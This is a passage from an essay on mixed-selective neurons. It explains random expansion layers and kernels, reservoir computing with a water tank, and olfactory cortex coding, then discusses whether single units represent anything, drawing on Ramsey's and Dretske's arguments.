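Part of the disagreement may come from which cells researchers record and analyse. Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, points out in The Transmitter that the studies that found specialised cells typically lowered a single electrode into the brain, which tends to miss quieter cells that respond to a range of stimuli. If researchers also discard neurons they can't interpret, as was common for decades, only cells with easily interpreted responses remain. Modern probes with many contacts collect a less biased sample.

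A "unit" in these recordings is the output of software that assigns spikes to neurons. If the software merges the spikes of a colour cell and a shape cell, the combined unit will look mixed. Merging only adds firing rates, though, so combining two pure cells can create linear but not nonlinear mixed selectivity. Reports of abundant linear mixing are therefore more vulnerable to this error than reports of nonlinear mixing.

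Large samples can still hide small groups. Fourteen thousand units spread over 43 regions average about 330 per region. A specialised type that made up 3% of a region would contribute about ten, which could easily go unnoticed among the other 320. The recordings also don't show each cell's molecular type or, in most cases, where its axon goes. The team told The Transmitter that the tools to match functional recordings to molecular profiles did not yet exist. Until they do, the finding of "no categories" covers only categories detectable from responses in the task.

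The task limits what kinds of selectivity an experiment can detect. In a mouse turning a wheel, a cell devoted to faces or to the smell of a rival would look unselective, or weakly and oddly mixed. A simple task may also not require specialised groups of neurons, even in a brain that uses them for other tasks. Alexis Dubreuil and colleagues trained artificial networks on standard neuroscience tasks and reported in 2022 that many tasks needed no grouping of units, but that tasks in which the same input called for different responses at different times needed distinct subpopulations. A cortex tested only on a single fixed rule might therefore appear to have no distinct categories of neurons because the rule is easy.

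Fusi accepts that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations, where chemicals such as dopamine have a greater influence. The group told the Zuckerman Institute that they were working with Ueli Rutishauser's laboratory at Caltech to look for the same pattern in humans, and wanted to know whether the task changes how specialised neurons appear. The mouse recordings can't answer the question that Wójcik and colleagues asked about the prefrontal cortex, because the mice had already learned the task when recording began. An experiment could answer it by following the same cells from an animal's first session through several tasks with conflicting demands, and comparing the distribution of selectivities before and after each one.

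## What it means for neurons to form an unlabelled basis

If a population's mixtures are random or nearly random, an experimenter can list what each cell prefers, but different wiring would have given a different list. A readout could have learned from either population. The term *unlabelled basis* describes a population that a readout uses in this way, so it is a claim about the readout as much as the cells.

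### What makes a basis unlabelled

Take m units whose responses to a condition x are h₁(x), …, h_m(x). A linear readout can compute any function of the form

f(x) = a₀ + a₁h₁(x) + … + a_m h_m(x),

and the units are a basis for these functions. (Strictly, a basis has no redundant members, whereas a random layer usually has far more units than dimensions.) The basis is unlabelled if the readout finds its weights from the units' activity and its own errors, with no information about what each unit prefers, and if a fresh unit from the same source could take any unit's place without loss once the readout had relearned its weights.

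*A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications* (Zhang and Vargas, 2023) gives two conditions for the liquid state machine, Maass's version of reservoir computing, and neither involves the preferences of individual units. Different inputs must put the network into different states, and the readout must be able to turn those states into the target outputs.

An unlabelled basis differs from a *distributed representation*, in which many units jointly represent each item and each unit helps to represent many items. The colour cell and the shape cell are a small example of a distributed representation, since a red circle corresponds to a pattern across both, yet each cell has an obvious label. Calling a representation distributed assumes that it has some content, which is spread over the units, while calling units an unlabelled basis leaves open whether they have any.

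The clearest opposite of an unlabelled basis is a code in which each cell has a known preferred value that the readout uses. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues decoded the direction of a monkey's reach by giving each motor cortex cell an arrow in its preferred direction, scaling the arrow by the cell's activity and adding up the arrows. Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and each fires at 1 + cos(d), where d is the angle between the reach and the cell's preferred direction. For a reach to the right, the rates are 2, 1, 0 and 1. The up and down arrows cancel, and the sum points right. If a second right-preferring cell replaces the up cell but is still given the up arrow, the rates become 2, 2, 0 and 1, and the sum points 27 degrees too high. If the new cell is given its correct arrow, the sum points 14 degrees too low, because the method also needs preferred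 directions spread evenly around the circle.

A trained linear readout of the same four cells, however, can recover every reach direction, because the rate of a right cell minus 1 is the cosine of the direction and 1 minus the rate of the down cell is the sine. The same cells can therefore be labelled for one readout and unlabelled for another, depending on how each readout gets its weights.

### The replacement test

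Following this definition, we can replace one unit with another random draw, retrain the readout and check whether anything is lost. The rectified unit that computed XOR earlier had weights (1, 0.5), and the readout 4h − 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ gave the product x₁x₂. Suppose we replace those weights with a new draw, (−2, 1).

| x₁, x₂ | Old unit | New unit | Retrained readout: −2h + 2 − 2x₁ + x₂ | Old readout applied to the new unit |
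|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| +, − | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| −, + | 0 | 3 | −1 | 11 |
| −, − | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

If x₁ is colour and x₂ is shape, the old unit responds most to red circles and is silent for anything blue. The new unit responds most to blue circles and is silent for anything red. The retrained readout still produces exactly the same product. Retraining matters because, with the old weights, the output has the right sign for only two of the four conditions (last column), which is chance.

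In general, a readout can recover x₁x₂ from one such unit by giving it a weight of 2/s, where s is the size of the smaller of the unit's two weights, with a minus sign if those weights have opposite signs. This gives 4 for the old unit and −2 for the new one. A unit with a small s needs a large readout weight, which magnifies its noise, so a swap can work in theory and fail in practice. If the unit's weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, s is below 0.1 in about 15% of draws, and the readout weight is then above 20. A test of whether anything is lost therefore has to measure how well the readout tolerates noise and how many examples it needs, as well as whether it can learn the task at all.

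Random units are interchangeable as draws, but two particular units may not be equivalent, because a unit's usefulness also depends on what the rest of the layer supplies. Suppose a readout loses the colour input x₁ and receives the old unit, the new unit and the shape input x₂. It still cannot compute XOR, even though it has three inputs and a threshold for four conditions. Twice the old unit's response plus the new unit's response is 3, 1, 3 and 1, which is just 2 + x₂, so the new unit adds nothing that the old unit and the shape input had not supplied. This happens only because the two units have the same ratio of shape weight to size of colour weight, and random draws from a continuous range almost never match so exactly.

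### Why random units are interchangeable

The XOR case is small enough to check by hand. For larger layers, the argument runs through a result about *ridge regression*, a standard way to train the readout of a random network. Ridge regression chooses the weights a that minimise

Σ_μ (y_μ − a·h(x_μ))² + ρ a·a,

where x_μ is training example μ, y_μ is the output it should produce, h(x_μ) is the list of all the units' responses to it, and ρ sets the penalty on large weights. (The constant a₀ can count as one more unit that always responds at 1.)

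Any choice of a splits into a part built from the training responses h(x_μ) and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on the output for any training example, but it increases the penalty, so the best a does not contain it. The weights are therefore a sum of training responses, a = Σ_μ c_μ h(x_μ), and the output for a new input x is

f(x) = Σ_μ c_μ h(x_μ)·h(x), with c = (G + ρI)⁻¹ y,

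where G is the table of inner products h(x_μ)·h(x_ν) between training responses and I is the identity matrix. Individual units have disappeared from the formula. Two hidden layers with the same inner products give the same output for every input, whatever their units prefer.

Bordelon, Pehlevan and Serre (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, reach the same conclusion for the simple error-correcting rule mentioned earlier, which a synapse might plausibly follow. The conclusion also holds for some nonlinear readouts. The paper calls the inner product, divided by the number of units, the code's *kernel*.

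For random units the kernel settles to a fixed value. The inner product divided by m is the average of φ(w·x)φ(w·x′) over the m units, and an average over many independent draws approaches its expected value,

k(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)].

The expected value depends on the distribution of the weights and not on any particular draw. Cho and Saul calculated it for several kinds of unit, and *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) treats it as the inner product that a large network with normally distributed random weights would compute. For rectified units with a threshold of zero and weights with a standard deviation of σ, *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives

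k(x, x′) = (σ²/2π) |x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where |x| is the length of x and θ is the angle between x and x′.

With σ = 1 and two inputs of ±1, the kernel is 1 between a condition and itself, 1/π or about 0.32 between conditions that differ in one input, and 0 between conditions that differ in both. These three values determine what a ridge readout will learn from a very large layer. The layer's support for a task is the sum of any one condition's kernel values with all four conditions, where a value counts as negative if the two conditions need opposite outputs. For colour the sum is 1 + 0.32 − 0.32 − 0 = 1, and for XOR it is 1 − 0.32 − 0.32 + 0 = 0.36. The selectivity cloud's variances along the colour and combination axes are in the same ratio. A readout trained on all four conditions with a penalty of 0.1, on the same scale, reproduces 1/1.1 or 91% of the colour signal and 0.36/0.46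 or 78% of the XOR signal. Every large layer from this distribution has the same bias towards colour and shape, although no two layers share a unit.

The kernel also stays the same if the whole activity space rotates, since rotation preserves lengths and angles. If the colour and shape cells' rates are written as deviations from a baseline, so that each is ±1, a 45-degree rotation gives new cells with rates (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The two pure cells have become two linear mixed ones, yet a ridge readout will make the same predictions from the same examples on any task. Bordelon and colleagues tested this with recordings of about 20,000 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex, taken while the animals saw gratings at different angles. They applied a random rotation to the population, which scrambled each neuron's preference for particular angles. Readouts of the original and rotated codes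 learned the same function and had the same error for every number of training examples.

### When a swap has a cost

The argument needs many units. With m rectified units of the kind above, the kernel between a condition and itself has a typical error of about 2.2/√m, which is 0.22 for 100 units and 0.02 for 10,000. Harris (2019), in *Additive function approximation in the brain*, gives a general bound in which the number of units needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs and slightly faster than the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes a little over four times as many units. Adding one unit to a large layer barely changes the average, but in a small layer the average depends noticeably on which units happen to be drawn.

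When there are few units, well-chosen ones usually outperform random ones. Bae, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Cerebellum as a kernel machine*, simulated layers of 5, 20 or 100 granule cells in which each cell responded most strongly to one stored input pattern, and compared them with random projections on a two-class task. The stored patterns generally gave better results, especially when the model added a cell for each sufficiently novel input and pruned others. Random projection was a close second in one setting, with five cells and as many irrelevant input dimensions as relevant ones, where there was little basis for choosing cells. The tuned cells meet the first condition of the definition but not the second. The model's Purkinje cell learns its weights in the ordinary way without using the cells' labels, but replacing the tuned cells with random ones usually makes performance worse.

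*On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that for any fixed collection of random features, there is a rectified neuron that no combination of them with small weights can approximate well. If the network's hidden weights were adjustable, one of its units could be adjusted to match that neuron. So a hidden unit that training has fitted to its task may have no adequate random substitute. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model that has both random and trained units. Its 1,000 recurrent units have fixed random weights, and any of them could be redrawn before training. One version adds a context neuron, trained to signal whether the monkey's task is in its searching or its repeating phase. This neuron feeds back into the network and makes its performance more robust, whereas a random unit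 in its place would not keep the phase in memory.

Wiring also limits what a layer can learn. Harris shows that if each hidden unit samples d inputs, the layer can learn only sums of functions of at most d inputs each, which rules out XOR when d = 1. Units with one input can replace one another but can't replace a unit with two inputs, which is why the definition refers to draws from the same source. But when the task is a sum of functions of a few inputs each, a sparsely wired layer needs many fewer examples to learn it.

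The readout's synapses can also break the symmetry. A readout with a single synapse can learn colour from a pure colour cell, but after the 45-degree rotation it needs both cells. Real neurons also usually either excite all their targets or inhibit them all. The replacement unit above needs a weight of −2, so an excitatory cell could not replace the old unit without an inhibitory neuron in between. Half of all random draws have this problem. Harris lists such sign constraints among the things the theory leaves out.

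Bordelon and colleagues mostly leave out noise by assuming that a stimulus always produces the same response. A rotation would not change independent noise of equal size in every cell. But the variability of spike counts usually grows with the firing rate, so a rotated population would have a different pattern of noise.

Which cells do what also matters because it affects how much energy the brain uses. Bordelon and colleagues compared recorded responses from visual cortex with random rotations of them, after giving each rotated version the baseline rates that kept its total activity lowest without any rate falling below zero. The real code used much less activity than the rotated ones, and its cells were more selective. A computer search for the code with the same kernel and the least activity found one that used even less, but the real code was much closer to it than the random rotations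 were. This kind of readout works equally well with any of these codes, but some require the animal to use more energy on spikes. Sharp tuning in a cell may therefore reflect energy saving, and is weak evidence that the readout depends on the cell's preference.

Everything above assumes that the readout learns after the swap. Without retraining, changing one unit would hardly affect a readout that sums 1,000 contributions of similar size, but changing all the units would make what it had learned useless.

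### A bucket of water as the expansion layer

The definition of an unlabelled basis doesn't require neurons. Maass's liquid state machine is named for the idea that inputs are like disturbances rippling across a pool, and in 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka of the University of Sussex built one with real water. *List of Physical Visualizations* describes how they suspended a transparent water tank over an overhead projector and used four LEGO motors to turn input values into vibrations. A camera recorded the ripples, and a simple perceptron learned from the images. It learned XOR, and it distinguished recordings of the spoken words "zero" and "one" much more accurately than a perceptron that received the sound without the water.

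XOR needs a nonlinear mixture, but small waves add their heights when they cross, so the nonlinearity has to come from something else, such as larger waves or the conversion of wave height to brightness in the projected image. Suppose, for illustration, that brightness equalled the square of the height. If the two motors raised the water at some spot by p and q, the brightness there would be p² + q² + 2pq, and 2pq is the product that XOR requires. Each patch of the image would then be a mixed unit, whose mixture depends on where the patch lies relative to the motors.

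The water also briefly retains traces of earlier inputs. An article in The Conversation explains a later water-wave computer with the example of someone throwing a stone into a bucket of water for each day of rain, using bigger stones for heavier rain. Waves from earlier stones are still moving when the next one lands, so the surface combines the effects of several recent days, and a readout can use it to make forecasts.

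The bucket should pass the replacement test about as well as anything could. If the camera moves a little, every patch becomes a new mixture, but a retrained perceptron should do about as well as before. Yadav (2024), in *Physical Reservoir Computing*, built a working version at the Technical University of Berlin and tested it on predicting XOR. The setup included the motors' positions, the water level and the distance to the wall where the image falls. None of these has a correct value that stands for anything, although some settings presumably separate the inputs better than others.

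The bucket is therefore a problem for the view that a unit represents something if it is useful to a readout, since a patch of rippling water can be as useful as a neuron. It also shows that forming an unlabelled basis is easy, because almost any system with enough varied, nonlinear and repeatable responses can do it.

### Arbitrary neurons in the olfactory cortex

The *piriform cortex*, the largest area of the olfactory cortex, is where neuroscientists have come closest to testing for an unlabelled basis in an animal. Its neurons appear to receive input from random collections of glomeruli, so an odour activates cells scattered in no evident spatial order. If these neurons form an unlabelled basis, an odour's activity pattern should have no built-in significance for behaviour, and the animal should be able to learn to associate any pattern with any response.

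In 2011 Gloria Choi and colleagues tested this without odours. They made small groups of piriform neurons in mice sensitive to light, at several places in the cortex, and paired activation of a group with a reward or a shock. Afterwards the light alone made the mice approach or flee, depending on the training. The mice could also learn different responses to different groups. Because the researchers had chosen the neurons arbitrarily, the odours those cells normally responded to did not determine what the mice learned.

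This is good evidence that readouts of the piriform cortex learn their weights from experience, but weaker evidence that the cells are interchangeable in everyday smelling. Light that drives a whole group of cells at once produces a signal that is easy to read out, and nearly any group could support a choice as coarse as approach or flight. A fuller test would swap cells within a working odour code and check whether animals could still make fine discriminations after retraining.

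After learning, the particular cells do matter. In a later experiment, researchers tagged the piriform neurons active while mice learned to fear an odour, then silenced them. The mice had trouble recalling the fear, though they could still detect odours and tell them apart. Reactivating the tagged neurons made the mice explore less. These manipulations are the animal equivalent of altering the hidden layer without retraining the readout. The results fit with *A Critique of Olfactory Objects*, which describes piriform patterns as contingent associations with an odour that form through exposure and differ between animals.

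The cortical amygdala, which also receives odour signals from the olfactory bulb, works differently. In *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*, researchers used TMT, an odour that mice avoid, to tag a sparse set of responsive neurons in either the front or the back of one part of this region. They estimate that the tagging made only a few hundred neurons sensitive to light. Without any training, mice avoided the light when it activated the front set and approached it when it activated the back set, so a back cell cannot replace a front cell. The back cells drove approach even though the researchers had selected them by their response to an odour that repels mice. The cells' effect on behaviour is fixed, but a list of the odours that excite them would not have predicted it.

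### Two random codes in one brain

An unlabelled code in the piriform cortex seems hard to reconcile with how consistently people perceive odours. If random wiring determines which cells respond to an odour, the left and right hemispheres must have different codes for it, and so must any two people. Yet an odour smells much the same on both sides, and people broadly agree that a lime smells more like a lemon than a rose. Evan Schaffer, then a postdoctoral researcher, told the Simons Foundation (2020) that critics of random wiring had also argued that it would make generalisation impossible. If the codes for limes and lemons were as different as those for any other pair of odours, learning about one would teach nothing about the other.

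In 2018 Schaffer and colleagues modelled the piriform cortex. In their model, random wiring makes the responses to similar odours less similar than they were in the olfactory bulb, but still related, just as similar mossy-fibre patterns shared more granule cells than unrelated ones did. Similar odours activate overlapping sets of cells in the left piriform cortex, and different sets that overlap to the same degree in the right.

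Each hemisphere is a separate draw from the same distribution, so with enough cells both have nearly the same kernel. Readouts that learn from the same examples will therefore generalise in the same way, although no cell on the left corresponds to one on the right. Similarly, two people whose olfactory bulbs group odours alike can generalise alike without having smelled all the same things. Schaffer said in the Kavli Foundation's *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose* that "a little bit of common experience" is enough.

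In the model, telling odours apart and sorting them into categories took far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex has, but all of them might be needed for the separate random codes in the two hemispheres to generalise consistently. As a rough calculation, suppose each cell responds to 10% of odours, so that two unrelated odours share 1% of the cells and two faintly similar ones share 1.5%. Among 1,000 cells, the similar pair shares 15 and the unrelated pair 10, and chance shifts such counts by about three, so the hemispheres would often disagree about which odour a third one resembles. Among a million cells, the counts are 15,000 and 10,000, and chance shifts them by only about a hundred, so the hemispheres would agree.

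This solution gives each hemisphere its own trained readout, so a readout trained on odours in one nostril would not be expected to transfer to the other. *Bilateral Alignment of Receptive Fields in the Olfactory Cortex* (Grimaud, Dorrell and colleagues, 2024) found that in mice it can. The researchers used a mask to deliver 15 odours to awake mice, one nostril at a time, and recorded single neurons in the anterior piriform cortex and a neighbouring olfactory area. Many neurons responded to the same odours through either nostril. A linear decoder trained to identify odours from one nostril did about as well on the other, and it got worse as the researchers removed the neurons with matching responses. Responses through the two nostrils still differed enough for a decoder to tell which one the odour had entered.

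Random wiring within each hemisphere cannot produce this match if the connections between the hemispheres are also random. Suppose a cell has weights w for odours from the nostril on its own side and independently drawn weights v for odours that reach it through the other hemisphere. The average of φ(w·x)φ(v·x′) over cells is then the average of φ(w·x) times the average of φ(v·x′). For odour signals of equal strength, this product is the same for every pair of odours, whether or not x and x′ are the same odour. Grimaud and colleagues reached the same result in their model, where similarities between odours were preserved within each nostril but disappeared between nostrils.

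To reproduce the data, they combined random connections between the hemispheres with connections from a Hebbian rule, which links cells that respond to the same odour. The model fit best when the Hebbian connections supplied 42% of the strength of the input from the other side. Ordinary breathing would provide the experience this rule needs, since an odour in the air normally enters both nostrils. On this account, the cells' preferences on one side still come from random wiring, but learning has aligned the other side's input with them, so a cell's responses through the two nostrils are no longer independent.

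At least part of the match between the nostrils has to arise in the cortex, unless an indirect pathway between the two olfactory bulbs is more active under conditions other than those Grimaud and colleagues tested. The glomeruli of the two bulbs come in matching pairs, and according to *Bilateral and unilateral odor processing and odor perception*, this pathway lets the output cells of one glomerulus activate those of its mirror image. Each hemisphere would then receive the same glomerular pattern whichever nostril the odour entered, and random wiring from bulb to cortex would preserve the match without the cortex aligning anything. But when Grimaud and colleagues imaged the glomeruli and recorded the bulb's output cells, they found no significant activation from the opposite nostril.

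## Whether a single mixed-selective neuron represents anything

If a readout can use a bucket of water, then being useful to a readout is not enough to make something a representation. William Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what else is needed, and it leads to a serious argument that a single expansion unit represents nothing.

### Why Ramsey thinks detectors fail

In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of the 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey complains that cognitive scientists now use "representation" for almost any inner state that causes something. If a state counts as a representation whenever particular inputs produce it, even a purely mechanical theory of the mind is full of representations. Ramsey therefore asks anyone who calls a state a representation to explain how it functions as one in a physical system, and how its content matters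 to what it does there.

He compares this with a biologist who claims to have found a pump. When asked how the structure works as a pump, the biologist replies that it absorbs a certain chemical. That describes a sponge rather than a pump, because a pump has to move something from one place to another.

Knowing why a state carries information is also different from knowing how it functions as a representation. A compass needle carries information about north because its position depends on north, but it functions as a representation because a traveller uses it to choose a direction. Someone could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing how travellers use the needle. Similarly, a neuron's tuning (how strongly it responds to each stimulus) doesn't show how anything in the brain uses the neuron. We can't explain that use by supposing there is an inner reader, because we would then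 have to explain how the reader understands what it reads.

Ramsey thinks some theories meet the challenge, especially those in which inner states stand for parts of the world as the lines on a map do. In a later chapter, *The receptor notion and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) argues that detector cells don't. On the "receptor notion", a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, explains that this notion is too broad, because it covers not only edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex and the prey-detecting mechanism of a Venus flytrap but also the firing pin of a gun, which moves whenever someone pulls the trigger. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, adds the immune system, which reliably reacts to infections without representing them. Ramsey concludes that receptors are only "relay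 switches".

Ward lists several critics of this view, including Robert Rupert, who argues that a scientific notion of representation need not match the everyday one, and that detectors can be genuine representations when they belong to a cognitive system. The paper version of *Representation Re-construed* agrees that it is absurd to say a firing pin represents anything, but responds with an improved receptor account.

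If Ramsey is right, the neuron in the opening example, which fires for red circles and blue squares, is a relay, and so is a cell that fires for red. Ramsey's challenge alone gives no reason to treat mixed cells differently from pure ones, so an argument against mixed cells in particular has to draw on how expansion layers work.

### The argument against individual content

The argument can be put in four steps:

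1. A state represents something only if its standing in for that thing helps to explain what the system does with it.
2. What an expansion unit contributes to the system is the dimension it adds.
3. Another random unit, with different responses, would have served as well.
4. So what this unit responds to does not explain the system's success.

If all this is right, the unit does not represent what it responds to. Two animals could both learn XOR and succeed on every trial, one with the rectified unit that responded most to red circles and the other with the redrawn unit that responded most to blue circles. An explanation that covers both can rely on the fact that each has a unit whose response is not a weighted sum of colour and shape. It can't rely on a preference for red circles, because only one of the animals has a unit with that preference.

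### Whether content has to explain anything

Ramsey requires a state's content to be relevant to its effects, and deliberately leaves open what "relevant" means. For the argument, it is enough that mentioning the content explains the system's behaviour better than leaving it out. For example, saying that a rat knows where the food is explains why it reaches the food from many different starting points, and a wrong belief about the food's location explains why it goes to the wrong place. It would be hard to show that content itself causes anything, because a neuron with the same spikes and synapses would have the same effects whatever it was about.

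Even some people who reject Ramsey's conclusion accept something like this. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, say that scientists shouldn't abandon possible lines of research just because philosophers want to exclude mere detectors. They also note that neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as light, which is why people see flashes when they press on their eyes. Scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light is connected with seeing. So what a neuron represents depends partly on the capacity scientists want to explain, not on its response alone.

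A more radical objection is that we don't need to know what a representation is. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, holds that representational language helps scientists use the structure of one thing as a model of another. An engineer who finds a computer on a beach will treat its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s because this helps to work out how the circuits are connected. Researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, have similarly treated its gears as standing for the motions of celestial bodies. The description only has to be useful, and Richmond thinks we can judge that without settling whether the gears really represent the moon.

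Someone trying to understand a layer of 1,000 random units would probably gain little from a list of 1,000 preferences. They could predict what a readout could learn from the number of units, their thresholds and the kernel (the similarity between the layer's responses to different inputs), without knowing what any one unit prefers. For a circuit of three cells, however, labelling each cell might be the quickest way to understand it.

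### What a unit adds to its layer

The second step, that a unit contributes the dimension it adds, is easiest to see with two cells that have very different preferences, the red-circle cell and the opening neuron. If a readout already receives the colour cell and the shape cell, the two mixed cells are equivalent, because

opening neuron = 2 × (red-circle cell) − (colour cell) − (shape cell) + 20.

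For a red square, this is 10 − 20 − 5 + 20 = 5. The two mixed cells have different labels but add the same dimension, so a readout can do the same things with either one by changing its weights, apart from differences in noise.

That dimension is just the product of colour and shape, though, so one could say that both cells represent whether colour and shape "match" in the sense of the XOR task. This works only because there was one dimension left to add. With three two-valued variables, the colour, shape and size cells and the readout's threshold provide four of the eight possible dimensions. The other four are three pairwise products and a three-way product, and a random unit will usually contain some of each. Which of them it adds depends on what the other units already supply, so its contribution isn't a property of the unit alone and is an odd candidate for what the unit represents.

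Most units in a large layer add no dimension. If 1,000 units respond to eight conditions, eight well-chosen units can span every available dimension, and the other 992 only make the readout less sensitive to noise. The second step of the argument should therefore be that a unit contributes to a set of varied responses from which the readout can build the required output. This correction helps the argument, because a unit's particular preference matters even less if the unit only helps to average out noise.

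However, this step can fail because of the readout. Suppose a downstream cell receives input only from the red-circle cell and starts an eye movement whenever that cell fires. The eye then moves for red circles because the red-circle cell fires for them, and the cell contributes its own response rather than a dimension. If learning or evolution set up this connection because red circles were worth looking at, there is a good case that the cell represents them. So the argument can apply to a cell in one circuit but not to the same cell, with the same mixed selectivity, in another.

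### Replaceable units and irrelevant detail

Something can be replaceable and still represent. A traveller can exchange one compass for another because both point north, and each still represents that direction. A thermometer couldn't replace the compass, however carefully the traveller studied its dial. The third step in the argument is the stronger claim that a unit with *different* responses would have served as well once the readout had relearned its weights. The earlier replacement test supports this for large random layers, but not for very small ones or for layers that training has fitted to a task.

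Some other random unit would have worked, but that doesn't show that the actual unit's tuning did nothing. Suppose a court convicts a thief because one witness saw the thief enter the house. Another witness, who never testified, saw the thief leave, and that testimony would have been enough to convict. What the first witness saw still helps to explain the conviction.

An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo suggests a reply. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet tile. "Because it was red" explains this better than "because it was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other red tile too. Similarly, citing a random unit's preferences to explain success is too specific. The better explanation is that the layer contained enough units with varied nonlinear responses. This makes the fourth step more modest, since the unit's tuning has some relevance to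 the success but is more specific than the explanation needs.

The tuning matters more when the circuit is disrupted. Suppose we silence the mixed unit in each of the two animals that learned XOR and don't let the readout relearn. The readouts were 4h − 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ for the old unit and −2h + 2 − 2x₁ + x₂ for the new one, and silencing a unit sets h to 0. The correct output is positive for red circles and blue squares and negative for the others.

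| Object | Correct sign | Output with the old unit silenced | Output with the new unit silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | + | −5 | 1 |
| Red square | − | −3 | −1 |
| Blue circle | − | −1 | 5 |
| Blue square | + | 1 | 3 |

The first animal now fails only on red circles and the second only on blue circles, which are the objects that their missing units preferred. So a unit's preference can explain an animal's errors even when it doesn't help explain its successes.

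I don't think this shows that individual units have content, though. Silencing a unit can change the output only for objects that made it fire, and the same is true of anything in a causal chain. If someone covered one patch of the water in the bucket computer, errors would also occur only for inputs that had disturbed that patch.

A more worrying problem is that the argument may prove too much. Rotating a population's activity can turn a colour cell and a shape cell into two linear mixed cells without changing what a ridge readout learns. If that shows that mixed cells have no individual content, it seems to show the same about the colour cell. One could accept this, because although a cell for red is easy to name, the name is a fact about our vocabulary, and a readout that learns weights for 10,000 cells at once doesn't use the name. The argument would then apply to any cells that feed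 learned readouts of large populations, mixed or not. The point is just easier to notice with mixed cells, because they have no convenient names to distract us.

### Recruitment by learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske's 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* suggests the most important objection. Dretske says a state *indicates* a condition if, in the relevant circumstances, the state occurs only when the condition holds. Smoke can indicate fire without representing it. For Dretske, a state starts to represent a condition when learning recruits it to cause some movement *because* it indicates that condition.

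Suppose an animal has an inner state that occurs only when there is a peanut on its left. When the animal reaches left in this state, it gets a peanut, and this reward strengthens the connection between the state and the reaching. The state now has the function of indicating a peanut on the left. If it later occurs when there is no peanut there, it fails to perform that function and so misrepresents.

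This looks like a direct answer to Ramsey, because the content explains why the brain is wired as it is. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* compares this with moving a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming explain why it has that effect. Dretske calls the first a triggering cause and the second a structuring cause. A neuron's spikes may trigger a movement, while what the neuron indicates is the structuring cause.

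Expansion units seem to fit this account well, because learning determines their readout weights even though chance determines what they respond to. It wouldn't matter that their tuning is accidental, just as it doesn't matter in natural selection that mutations are accidental. Nor would it matter that another unit could have done the job, because learning recruited this one.

Some philosophers reject Dretske's account even for simple detectors. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that combining correlation with biological function, as Dretske does, doesn't produce representation, though it points towards a better theory. Ramsey thinks Dretske asks exactly the right questions but ends up describing something that isn't recognisably representational. Even if Dretske is right about the peanut, it doesn't follow that each expansion unit gains content when a readout learns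 to use it, because learning may set the unit's weight for reasons other than what the unit indicates.

### Weights that do not follow tuning

A readout that learns from its errors fits all its weights together. The weight of one cell therefore depends on what the other cells do. Suppose that an animal needs to estimate a signal s, and that two cells respond as follows:

A = s + n
B = n + 0.5s

Here n is an unwanted fluctuation that both cells share and that is independent of s. Both cells respond more strongly when s increases. If s and n vary equally, the correlation with s is about 0.71 for A and 0.45 for B. An experimenter would say that both cells are positively tuned to s. But the readout that recovers s perfectly is

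2A − 2B = 2s + 2n − 2n − s = s.

The weight on B is negative, so the readout's estimate of s goes down when B fires more. B is useful because it lets the readout subtract n, but the weight on A has to compensate for B's own response to s.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an even simpler case. One recording channel contains a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and another contains only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal. The two weights are equal in magnitude, though the second channel contains no brain signal.

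Haufe and colleagues also construct an example in which a channel that looks useless on its own gets the larger weight. The average activity in channel 1 differs by 3 units between two experimental conditions, while the average in channel 2 is the same in both. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation with the correct answer is 0.83 for channel 1 alone, 0.04 for channel 2 alone and 0.92 for the weighted combination. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide which tissue was safe to cut could remove the wrong part of the brain.

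For a linear readout, the cells' tuning can be recovered by multiplying the weights by the cells' covariance matrix and dividing by the variance of the readout's output. In the example with A and B, if s and n each have a variance of 1, the variances of the cells are 2 and 1.25 and their covariance is 1.5. Cell A gets 2 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, and cell B gets 2 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.25 = 0.5, which are the amounts of s they contain. Researchers now use this conversion routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applied it to recordings of the brain's magnetic activity, because a decoder may give weight to places with no relevant signal just to cancel shared noise.

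This is a problem for the objection from learning. On Dretske's account, B should represent s only if learning gave B its influence because B indicates s. But B has the wrong influence for that. Perhaps learning recruited B because it indicates n, but B doesn't track n cleanly either. B has its weight because of how both cells relate to s and n. One could say that the pair gained the function of indicating s, but that is a claim about a population, not about B.

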